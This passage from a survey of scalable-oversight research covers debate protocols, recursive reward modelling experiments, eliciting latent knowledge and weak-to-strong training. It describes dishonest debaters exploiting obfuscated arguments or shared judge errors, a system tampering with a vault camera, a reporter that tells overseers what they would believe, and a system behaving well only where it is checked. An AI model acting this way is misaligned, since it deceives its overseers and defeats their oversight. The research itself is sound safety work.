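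A proof with twelve necessary steps is much less stable. Bob can deny it by saying that one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. He is then wrong by only 1/12 about each step, so ρ is 12. Arguments that collect evidence from many places suit this protocol better than long chains of reasoning.

In a debate with d levels of splitting, the two main guarantees are:

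- **Completeness:** if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who holds her average earnings to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here P is the probability that her opening answer is right, and η is an allowance for error that can be as small as one likes, though a smaller η means more work for Bob.

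Soundness does not require stability, because a lying Alice cannot do well by choosing a fragile argument when Bob can doubt it without finding the flaw. But Bob can also doubt a fragile argument that is correct. Obfuscation used to threaten soundness by letting false claims win, but under the new protocol it threatens completeness, because true claims can lose. This failure is safer, though it could leave the trained system unable to help with questions that have only fragile arguments.

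The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and they are listed as authors on the July 2026 version. The new definition limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability, whereas the old one used conditional probabilities, which are calculated by assuming something about the other subclaims.

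The guarantee for Bob includes a bound on his work that contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve, so the drug example would already have too many subclaims if one applied the proof literally. The proof also doesn't provide a usable way to train Bob, because it constructs him by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the true answers, which nobody has during real training. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but assumption 8, that training finds good enough play, remains open.

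### Doubts about the protocol's relevance

One critic argued in an online discussion that the result should not much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. The critic said a judge could always achieve soundness by refusing to trust any argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting long honest arguments while rejecting dishonest ones that look similar, and the critic did not think the protocol did this for the examples that had first revealed the problem.

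Supporters of the protocol agreed that experiments were needed. They pointed to a proof that stable arguments exist whenever a claim has enough independent evidence, but they did not settle how often real questions have such evidence. A judge would also have to recognise whether the evidence is independent, because twelve studies that all reuse the same faulty data are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve. I find the critic persuasive about arguments like those in the physics debates, which often depended on a few essential steps. The protocol is more promising for questions such as whether a body of research supports a treatment.

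Another reader asked why Alice could not hide a known flaw from Bob. The reply was that the theory assumes both debaters have the same knowledge and skills, as two copies of one model would, and that it helps if Bob can see Alice's reasoning. The guarantee no longer applies if Alice is a much stronger model than Bob, so the new protocol also depends on assumption 10, that the debaters are about equally strong.

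Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that debaters could settle mathematical subclaims with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on less exact evidence.

### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted the bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. They considered computations built as circuits, which are networks of simple operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the output of that gate and its two inputs, so the total is at most

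log₂(number of gates) + 3

For a circuit with about a million gates, that is 23 bits. No protocol can do much better if the answer depends on all n bits of the question. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, has at most about 2^ℓ different bits they could end up reading, so ℓ must be at least about log₂(n). More generally, they proved that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE.

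These results again assume all-powerful debaters, so they do not address obfuscation. Judging can also take a long time even if the judge reads few bits. In the physics debates, judges sometimes had to read earlier rounds to understand the claims in the last one.

### When judges share a mistake

A human judgement still settles the final step of each of these debates. The 2023 protocol tolerates random disagreement, but not questions that most people get wrong in the same way. A dishonest debater who can choose where the argument ends needs only one such question to win. If an argument can end at any of 1,000 questions and people systematically misjudge 1% of them, that debater has about ten to choose from.

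Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. Diversity matters because extra votes help only when people make different mistakes. If seven judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 87% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. On a question where each judge has only a 30% chance of being right, a majority of seven independent judges has a 13% chance.

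Experiments on people and models support the concern about shared errors:

- **Human judges:** Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used persuasive tactics such as logical fallacies, needless jargon or extra length. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side on average, whether it was right or wrong. The opponent's words stayed the same, so nobody could point out the tactic, and the researchers had kept only tactics that swayed at least one AI judge. The experiment shows that the weakness exists, but not how large it would be against an opponent who could respond.
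- **Human juries:** in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people judging alone were right 57.6% of the time after a debate. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%. These figures come from partly different groups, so they are only suggestive.
- **AI juries:** Carro and colleagues found no reliable gain from using seven AI judges instead of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, but not in panels built from one model. Outside debate, *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best jury of three models beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes.

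*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes human error in its theory of conversations with a single AI adviser. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Users of the method have to supply both rates, and Liu and colleagues' result suggests that an error rate measured on ordinary arguments may be too low for arguments designed to mislead.

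Experiments have tested stability and the estimator's role less than judge error. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' list of open questions still included when real arguments are stable and how to build their protocol's main features into language model training. A Google DeepMind training experiment the following month, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), used a simpler format in which one model wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, another criticised it, and the first replied before a judge decided. The solutions were short enough to write out in full, so the experiment largely met the assumption behind doubly-efficient debate and did not address the problem of very long arguments.

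## Language models that help human raters

While theorists were revising debate, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic gave human raters a language model to help them judge AI work. This is the central idea of recursive reward modelling, which Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, describes as a series of levels. People can judge level-one tasks on their own, level-two tasks with a helper trained at level one, and level-three tasks with a helper trained at level two. Writing a large program may be a level-two task, because a person who would never find its bugs alone can still confirm a bug that a helper points out.

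An experiment can carry out only part of this procedure. Researchers can supply a ready-made helper instead of training one, or they can measure the assisted judgments without using them to train the next agent.

### Summarising whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarise novels. Judging such a summary properly means reading the novel, which took their raters over twelve hours on average. The researchers wanted raters to give useful feedback without reading the novel.

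A fixed program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the model summarised each passage. The program then joined these summaries in order, 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarised each group. This repeated until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages, and the tree of summaries usually had four layers. The same model worked in every layer, since each task was to shorten a text. It also received earlier summaries from the same layer to help it follow the story.

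Training followed the usual sequence for reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of summaries the model had written. Comparing two summaries took about a third as long as writing one, and once the model was reasonably good, an hour of comparisons improved it more than an hour of writing did.

Raters judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which above the bottom layer consisted of the model's own earlier summaries. If one of these wrongly reported that a character had died, a rater one layer up would count a summary that repeated this error as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred raters to judge against the book, using the lower summaries as a guide and consulting the original when necessary. They chose the simpler version because the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time and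 the alternative would have complicated both the software and the raters' work.

This choice changed what assisted evaluation meant in the experiment. At Leike's level two, a helper lets people judge something they could not judge alone. Here, anybody could compare a short summary with a few pages of text, so each judgment was a level-one task. Only a test on whole books could show whether good summaries of short passages led to a good summary of the book.

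For that test, the researchers used the 40 most popular books published in 2020 according to Goodreads, a book-review website. GPT-3 had not seen these books in training. Two people read each book, wrote a summary of it, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5. Summaries written by people averaged about 6, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). Most of the model's summaries were clearly worse than the human ones, and many read like a list of events.

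The researchers also trained one model only on the first subtree, meaning the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the single summary that combined them. It did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree. This is encouraging if people can supervise only the lower layers, because the skill carried over to layers where the model had received no feedback. But the experiment found no benefit from collecting human feedback on the higher layers, which is what recursive reward modelling adds to ordinary reward modelling.

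Further training on the full tree made the largest model worse. Wu and colleagues suspected that poor summaries in the lower layers made comparisons in the upper layers less reliable, since raters agreed less when the input was incoherent, but they could not rule out a bug in their code.

### Compounding errors

Ratings for whole books were significantly lower than ratings for any of the separate steps. Wu and colleagues put this down to errors that accumulated from layer to layer. A simple calculation shows how quickly that can happen. If a task has 64 independent steps and each is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are right is

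0.99^64 ≈ 0.53

It falls to 13% with 200 steps, the number of passages in an average book. If each step were 99.9% reliable, the figure for 64 steps would rise to 94%.

Summaries fail somewhat differently, because a wrong detail often disappears when the next summary leaves it out, while a mistake about something important can reach the final summary. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The model had only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance. A rater with the same passage might have made the same mistake.

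Some information would be lost even if every step were perfect. A detail in a mystery novel may seem trivial until the last chapter. Resentment between two characters may build up through many small incidents, none of which belongs in a summary of its chapter. Both cases violate assumption 14, that dividing the work leaves out nothing that matters.

The researchers left out distillation, the step in which one model learns to give the final answer without the tree. It would have required a model that could read a whole book at once, and it would have saved little computation because most of the work went into summarising individual passages. Without distillation, the tree had to run again for every new book, but a reader could trace a claim in the final summary back to the passage it came from. The experiment could not test whether a model that learned to reproduce the tree's answers would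 remain as trustworthy as the tree.

### Was it alignment research?

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader assumed the project came from the usual incentives to make AI more capable, and asked whether others saw more of a connection with alignment. Christiano, who managed the team with Leike, replied that it was "primarily motivated as a first experiment in doing recursive oversight". The project mattered for alignment because the human effort needed for each judgment hardly grew with the length of the book.

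Christiano partly agreed with the reader. He said that applying a model that can read only a few pages at a time to whole books is more about capabilities than alignment. An alignment experiment would do better to test oversight on the longest text the model can handle, which calls for models that can read more at once than GPT-3 could. In the book experiment, the model needed the books divided into passages as much as the raters did.

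Christiano also thought that the team "should probably have gone straight for more complicated decompositions". If a character in the second chapter was missing from the summary of the first, a better system could find out who the character was by querying a copy of the model that had read the first chapter. The fixed program had no way to make such a query. Christiano expected that without such methods, developers would eventually fall back on whatever they could measure for a task as a whole. For example, they might reward a plan because it scored well when carried out, since they could not judge beforehand whether it was good.

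The reader accepted the connection but thought that supervising an AI system's plans would be more like summarising *Alice in Wonderland* with its pages shuffled. Both had a point. The project's aim was oversight, and it showed that people can train a useful summariser of long books without reading the books. It provides little evidence about a summariser that tries to mislead its raters, because everyone above the bottom layer assumed the summaries below were correct.

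### Critiques and planted flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, gave OpenAI's raters a different kind of help by having a model criticise its own answers to questions about a text, such as "Summarize the story's setting". In one example, the model answered that a story was set in a medieval kingdom, then criticised the answer for not mentioning that the kingdom is in a video game. A rater who had missed this could confirm it by rereading the text.

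The model learned to criticise by imitating critiques that people had written. In the main experiment, raters listed every flaw they could find in an answer, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. Raters who had the critiques listed about 50% more flaws. Among answers written by the model, raters found flaws in 54% when working alone and in 78% when they had the critiques.

People who see eight complaints may accept some bad ones. To check for this, the researchers had some writers put a subtle flaw in their answers and record what it was. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help. The writers judged 73% of the raters' other objections valid when the raters worked alone and 71% when they had help, so the critiques did help people see real flaws. Raters still missed more than half of the planted flaws, although they had no time limit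 and seldom spent more than ten minutes on the task.

A helper cannot warn a rater about a flaw that it can detect but not put into words. Saunders and colleagues looked for such a gap by having a model write two answers to the same question and choosing between them in two ways:

- **Detection:** the model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower estimate.
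- **Critique:** the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges how serious each critique is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious one.

If detection picks better answers than critique does, the model's estimates contain information that its critiques leave out. Detection did pick better summaries, by about the same margin for large models as for small ones. On artificial tasks, detection did better on a logic puzzle, while critique did better on addition and on a reading test.

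Saunders and colleagues pointed out that the gap for summaries might arise because a model recognises the writing style of a person whose answers are often flawed, without having found anything wrong with the answer at hand. In that case, the model would not be withholding a specific objection from its critique, because it would have none. They still regarded the general problem as serious, because their whole approach assumes that somebody can put into words what is wrong with a bad answer.

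### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) had proposed another way to find out whether help works, besides planting flaws. Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, observed that GPT-3 had learned from a great deal of medical text and could probably give better health advice than strangers on the internet, but by default it wrote what such a stranger might write. The challenge was to get its best advice when the people training it knew less medicine than it did.

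Cotra suggested choosing a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, an arrangement known as sandwiching. The less capable group tries to get expert-level work from the model without help from the experts, who then check the result. For example, people who cannot program might train a model to write code, or people who speak only English might train one to translate into French. They could use other models to explain technical terms, or divide the problem among many people. Cotra wanted tasks for which nobody can write a formula for success, which excludes Go. Cotra also wanted methods that do not depend on the researchers' knowledge of the subject.

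In the discussion of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, one commenter thought the most likely failure was a system "designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". Sandwiching guards against this by having experts make the final judgment, so it works only for tasks on which trustworthy experts exist. Leike preferred planted flaws partly because they do not require such experts, although they may not resemble the flaws that AI systems produce naturally.

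Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simplified version of Cotra's test in 2022. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant that made frequent mistakes. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. The other was about short stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each question, which was not enough time to read the story.

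| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people, each with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A person working with the model did about ten percentage points better than the model's best result, and far better than a person working alone. Participants worked out their own methods. Many learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. For exam questions, some started a new conversation for each option and asked whether it was true, so that one answer would not influence the next. For stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the text.

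Two features of the design made success easier. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which methods worked, whereas real overseers would have to judge their methods without an answer key. The researchers also excluded one of the five participants on each task, because that person alone had outscored the model. This left only participants who were less capable than the model, as sandwiching requires, but made it harder to observe cases in which help fails.

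The participants were also too confident. On exam questions their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the assistant's help. When the weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Training a model on just these answers would teach it a wrong answer for about one question in five.

Bowman and colleagues presented the experiment as a baseline for later methods to improve on. Anthropic had trained the assistant beforehand, participants could only talk to it, and their answers were not used for training. The experiment therefore tested whether people can get reliable work out of an existing, unreliable assistant.

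### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques again in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, using a stronger model and harder material. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model from the GPT-4 family, reviewed code written by ChatGPT. Unlike the 2022 critic, it was trained on human preferences with reinforcement learning.

Somebody had to judge whether the model's critiques were right, and reviewers could not always tell. The researchers therefore paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The same programmers then ranked several critiques of that code, and could easily see which ones had caught the bug they had inserted. To keep the bugs difficult, the programmers were supposed to check that an existing critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

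Training a critic requires people to judge critiques well, which they can do more easily when the bugs have been inserted deliberately. But this method only covers bugs that a person can think of and insert, and these differ from the mistakes that models make. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less about which critique was better.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own errors. The 63% figure is a better guide to ordinary use, although those errors were fairly easy and a person had already caught each of them once.

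CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques included more real bugs but also more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance with a search that generated 28 critiques and scored them partly on length, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have had to train a separate model for each setting, which was too expensive.

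Human reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone. The assisted reviewers caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself and invented fewer, so their main contribution in this experiment was removing false alarms.

A further test used ChatGPT training data that one rater had called flawless, most of it unrelated to code. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and 24% of the time agreed that it deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second person rated supposedly flawless answers without critiques, they gave a substantially lower rating 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% figure covers only answers it had picked out as suspicious. But picking out suspicious answers is useful to a company with limited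 time for second reviews.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a new model on the improved judgments. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but said it might not, because critics could introduce new, consistent biases that training would then reinforce. They called critique only the first step of recursive reward modelling and said they did not know when to add another.

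### How much of the recursion ran

The later studies used stronger models and more realistic work, but they ran less of the procedure than the book experiment had.

| Experiment | Where the helper came from | What the assisted judgments trained |
|---|---|---|
| Book summaries, 2021 | Human feedback on the lower layers of the same task | The same model, in up to four layers |
| Critiques of summaries, 2022 | Imitation of critiques written by people | Nothing |
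| Exam and story questions, 2022 | A chat assistant supplied ready-made | Nothing |
| Critiques of code, 2024 | Reinforcement learning from human rankings | Nothing |

The two critique experiments trained a helper at level one and measured how well it helped people with level-two judgments. They tested a useful version of assumption 13 (that evaluating is easier than producing), namely that people can often confirm a flaw they would not have found. None of the last three experiments could test assumption 15, that errors stay bounded as each agent helps to train the next, because none of them trained a next agent. The book experiment did pass work through several layers, and quality fell.

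At level three, the helper would do work that people cannot check directly, and Leike did not know how they would tell when to trust it. A capable system might judge a task's level better than its overseers, and behave well only on the tasks they could evaluate.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) explored a less demanding kind of recursion, in which the layers are critiques of a single answer. Its hypothesis is that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original work. Someone reviewing a long mathematical proof has to examine all of it, but someone reviewing a critique can go straight to the step it disputes. In experiments, people evaluated more accurately at the higher level with similar time and effort, and the researchers extended the chain to critiques of critiques of critiques. However, the last judge considers a narrower question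 than the first, so if the original critique misses the fatal step in the proof, even a careful review of that critique may not uncover it.

### When raters follow the helper

Teams of humans and CriticGPT had not found more bugs than CriticGPT alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked how people could still contribute when the AI system is the better judge. They had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences written by Google's language model Gemini for factual accuracy. The AI system, which could search the web, was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters.

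However, on the 280 sentences where the AI system was least confident, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI system only 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off after seeing which values worked best on the same data, so the gain may be a little smaller on new sentences.

They then gave the raters various kinds of help with the difficult sentences. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published by the same company earlier that year, had warned that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Jain and colleagues similarly found that raters relied too heavily on the AI system when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence. When raters saw only the search results and quotations it had collected, they benefited where the AI system was right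 and did not suffer where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. As raters improved with practice, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) extended this question to a much wider range of work, with 416 raters and 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deception by AI systems and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Votes of three people working alone were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The people and the model made different mistakes, so always choosing the correct answer when they disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

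The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the task into subtasks, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. This resembles the decomposition described in the 2018 proposals, but in practice Gemini left very little to the raters. On one set of questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the subtasks, so the raters mostly reviewed its answers.

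Overall accuracy hardly moved, at 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. The averages conceal a change that matters more for oversight:

| Human accuracy on questions that | Alone | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On questions that the models answered correctly, human accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 points with Gemini. The help had made people's judgments more like the model's, including where the model was mistaken. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish causation, and the helpers could not search the web, which probably made them worse at factual questions. The result still raises a concern for recursive reward modelling, because its helpers might be copies of the system they help to evaluate. Such a helper is likely to miss the same things as the system, and human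 judgment is most valuable in those cases.

Shi and colleagues' results also show why a rise in average accuracy, which Bowman and colleagues had reported, is not enough to establish that help improves oversight. In one set of tasks, raters working alone recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans. With Sonnet's suggestions they recognised 81.2%, although they became better at recognising the safe ones.

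## Experiments that keep the weak supervisor: latent knowledge and weak-to-strong training

The helpers in the previous experiments sometimes led raters towards the model's mistakes. Another line of research leaves the human judge unaided and studies how to get a capable model to report what it has learned, even when its trainers would sometimes reward a wrong answer.

### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a plan, which is a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video people would approve of. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with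 the camera, and its video would look just as good as if the diamond were safe.

To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the swap in some form. That representation is latent knowledge, information inside a model that shapes its predictions without appearing in them. Christiano and colleagues wanted to add a reporter, an extra part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

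The obvious way to train a reporter is to use simple situations in which people are sure what happened. At least two very different reporters would do well:

- **The direct translator** takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

Their answers are identical throughout training, because people understood every training example. They differ only when a plan is good enough to fool people. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people mislabelled some of the training examples, the human simulator would score higher than the direct translator, because it reproduces their mistakes. The example shows how assumption 16, that good behaviour continues in situations training did not cover,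 could fail without any sign during training.

Debate or amplification might help people label harder examples. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that such methods work, and still found a gap. People assisted by AI learn by something like science, proposing explanations and testing them, while the predictor learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical settings to reduce its errors. Some knowledge may take far fewer resources to acquire by gradient descent. For example, a successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, might take far fewer resources to train than a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. With the same resources, the assisted people would then know less than the predictor, and a reporter could do well by simulating those people.

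Christiano and colleagues tested ideas in a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it would produce a bad reporter. The case must be possible but need not be likely. The breaker must also show that the model would give a plainly wrong answer to a straightforward question despite having the knowledge to answer it correctly. They wanted a method for which nobody could think of a counterexample, because they feared that a method that works on human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, with little warning. They also expected working through simple cases on paper to be faster than running experiments.

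### Searching a model for truth

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) took up a similar problem but treated it as one where experiments with existing models could make progress. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

For each yes-or-no question, the researchers write two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They collect the activations for both and subtract the average for all statements with the same ending, so that the words "Yes" and "No" do not stand out. A probe, which is a small formula applied to the activations, then gives each statement a probability of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of this loss over all the questions:

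loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one. The second penalises hedging, since a probe that always answered 0.5 would otherwise score perfectly. If a probe gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

The training uses no correct answers. But a probe that is certain of "yes" and one that is certain of "no" both have a loss of zero, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions. That choice uses the correct answers and guarantees an accuracy of at least 50%.

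| Method | Average accuracy, five models and ten datasets |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 62.8% |
| The model's own answers, adjusted to balance the two options | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| A probe trained on correct answers | 83.7% |

CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the adjusted answers and the probe trained on correct ones. A more relevant test for latent knowledge placed several wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models' accuracy held up, but UnifiedQA's adjusted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seems to have represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. But Burns and colleagues found that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

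Collin Burns saw the probe as part of a larger plan. A future model trained to predict text might contain a few features that behave like truth, such as what a person would say and what the model itself treats as true. Researchers could find all of them with methods like CCS, then compare them on questions that nobody can answer. The feature for human opinion should be near 50% on these questions, while the feature for the model's own view should be confident. Burns preferred methods without human labels because he saw no obvious reason for them to fail on questions beyond human knowledge. Christiano thought the core issue was how simply a model represents the truth. If the representation is simple enough, a probe trained on human labels should succeed too.

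### Probes that find the most prominent feature

The loss has a weakness: a probe can reduce it to zero by tracking any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the letter k. Such a probe gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 for questions with a k, and does the reverse for the others. The probabilities always add up to one and the probe is always certain, so its loss is zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this for every such property. The proof does not show which property a probe will actually find, so they tested that experimentally.

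In the first two experiments, the probes were supposed to learn whether a film review was positive. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word every time. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned her opinion instead.

In a subtler version, the task was to identify the topic of a text. In the prompt, Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Simpler methods were less affected this time.

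These results resemble the human simulator, since the probe tracks what somebody believes rather than what is true. However, Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the probe in the film-review experiment might only be detecting whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the statement, so the resemblance is uncertain.

They also found that principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most, made predictions similar to those of CCS without using consistency. The original paper had reported 70.1% accuracy for a version of this method, against 71.2% for CCS. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from comparing paired statements, and little from requiring consistency. Subtracting the averages removes the most obvious difference between the pairs, but as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes,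 the next most obvious difference need not be knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues doubted that the truth-like features would be few enough to list. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs can be consistent. Some of these sets would also pass Burns's proposed test with unanswerable questions, because a devoted astrologer, for example, is confident about many questions that nobody can answer.

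Burns and colleagues knew of no existing setup for testing their probe on a model that lies. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to answer wrongly in a particular context and correctly in others. Experimenters have good reason to think such a model could give the right answer even when it answers wrongly, and they can check whether a probe recovers it. This test can expose a bad probe, but a good result is weaker evidence because the researchers planted the errors and knew the correct answers.

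### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns next worked on a different stand-in for the problem at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and the superhuman system with a large one. The arrangement resembles sandwiching, with a small model in place of the non-experts. It has three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct answers, then have it label new questions. Some of its labels are wrong.
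2. Train the large model, called the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could have done. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The result is a score called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. A student that is right 75% of the time has a PGR of 15/30, or 50%. A student that copies all the supervisor's mistakes scores 0%, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 100%. The score is relative, so a PGR of 80% here would mean 84% accuracy, with 16% of answers still wrong.

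A student can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a lot from text. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some representation of whether code does what the user asked. Labels that are usually right may be enough to get the model to use that representation, without teaching it anything new.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

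| Task | PGR from training on the weak labels alone | Effect of the best additional method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | With the smallest supervisor and largest student, a rise from about 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, and above 40% for some pairs close in size | Clear gains, especially for larger students |
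| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | An improvement of about 10–20% |

For the language questions, the additional method rewarded the student for sticking to its own confident predictions when they conflicted with the labels. It slightly reduced the performance of small students and failed on some datasets.

For chess, the researchers used a chain of models, each labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one. This is a small test of assumption 15, that errors stay bounded as each system helps to train the next. In chess, the chain worked better than having the smallest model label puzzles directly for the largest, but chains helped only a little with language questions and not at all with preferences.

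The preference task is the closest to real alignment work, because a reward model has to make this kind of prediction. The method also did worst on this task. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about this and other OpenAI experiments, Leike (2024) said that the preference task was the one that really mattered, and took the poor result as some evidence that training on human feedback will not scale to systems that outperform their raters.

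Training the large model on the weak supervisor's flawed labels made the right answers easier to read from its activations, which connects this work with the probes. A simple probe trained on correct answers scored 72% on the original model and 78% after the model had trained on the weak labels. Training the whole model on correct answers gave 82%.

### How a small model differs from a person

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues named two ways in which their experiment might be too optimistic.

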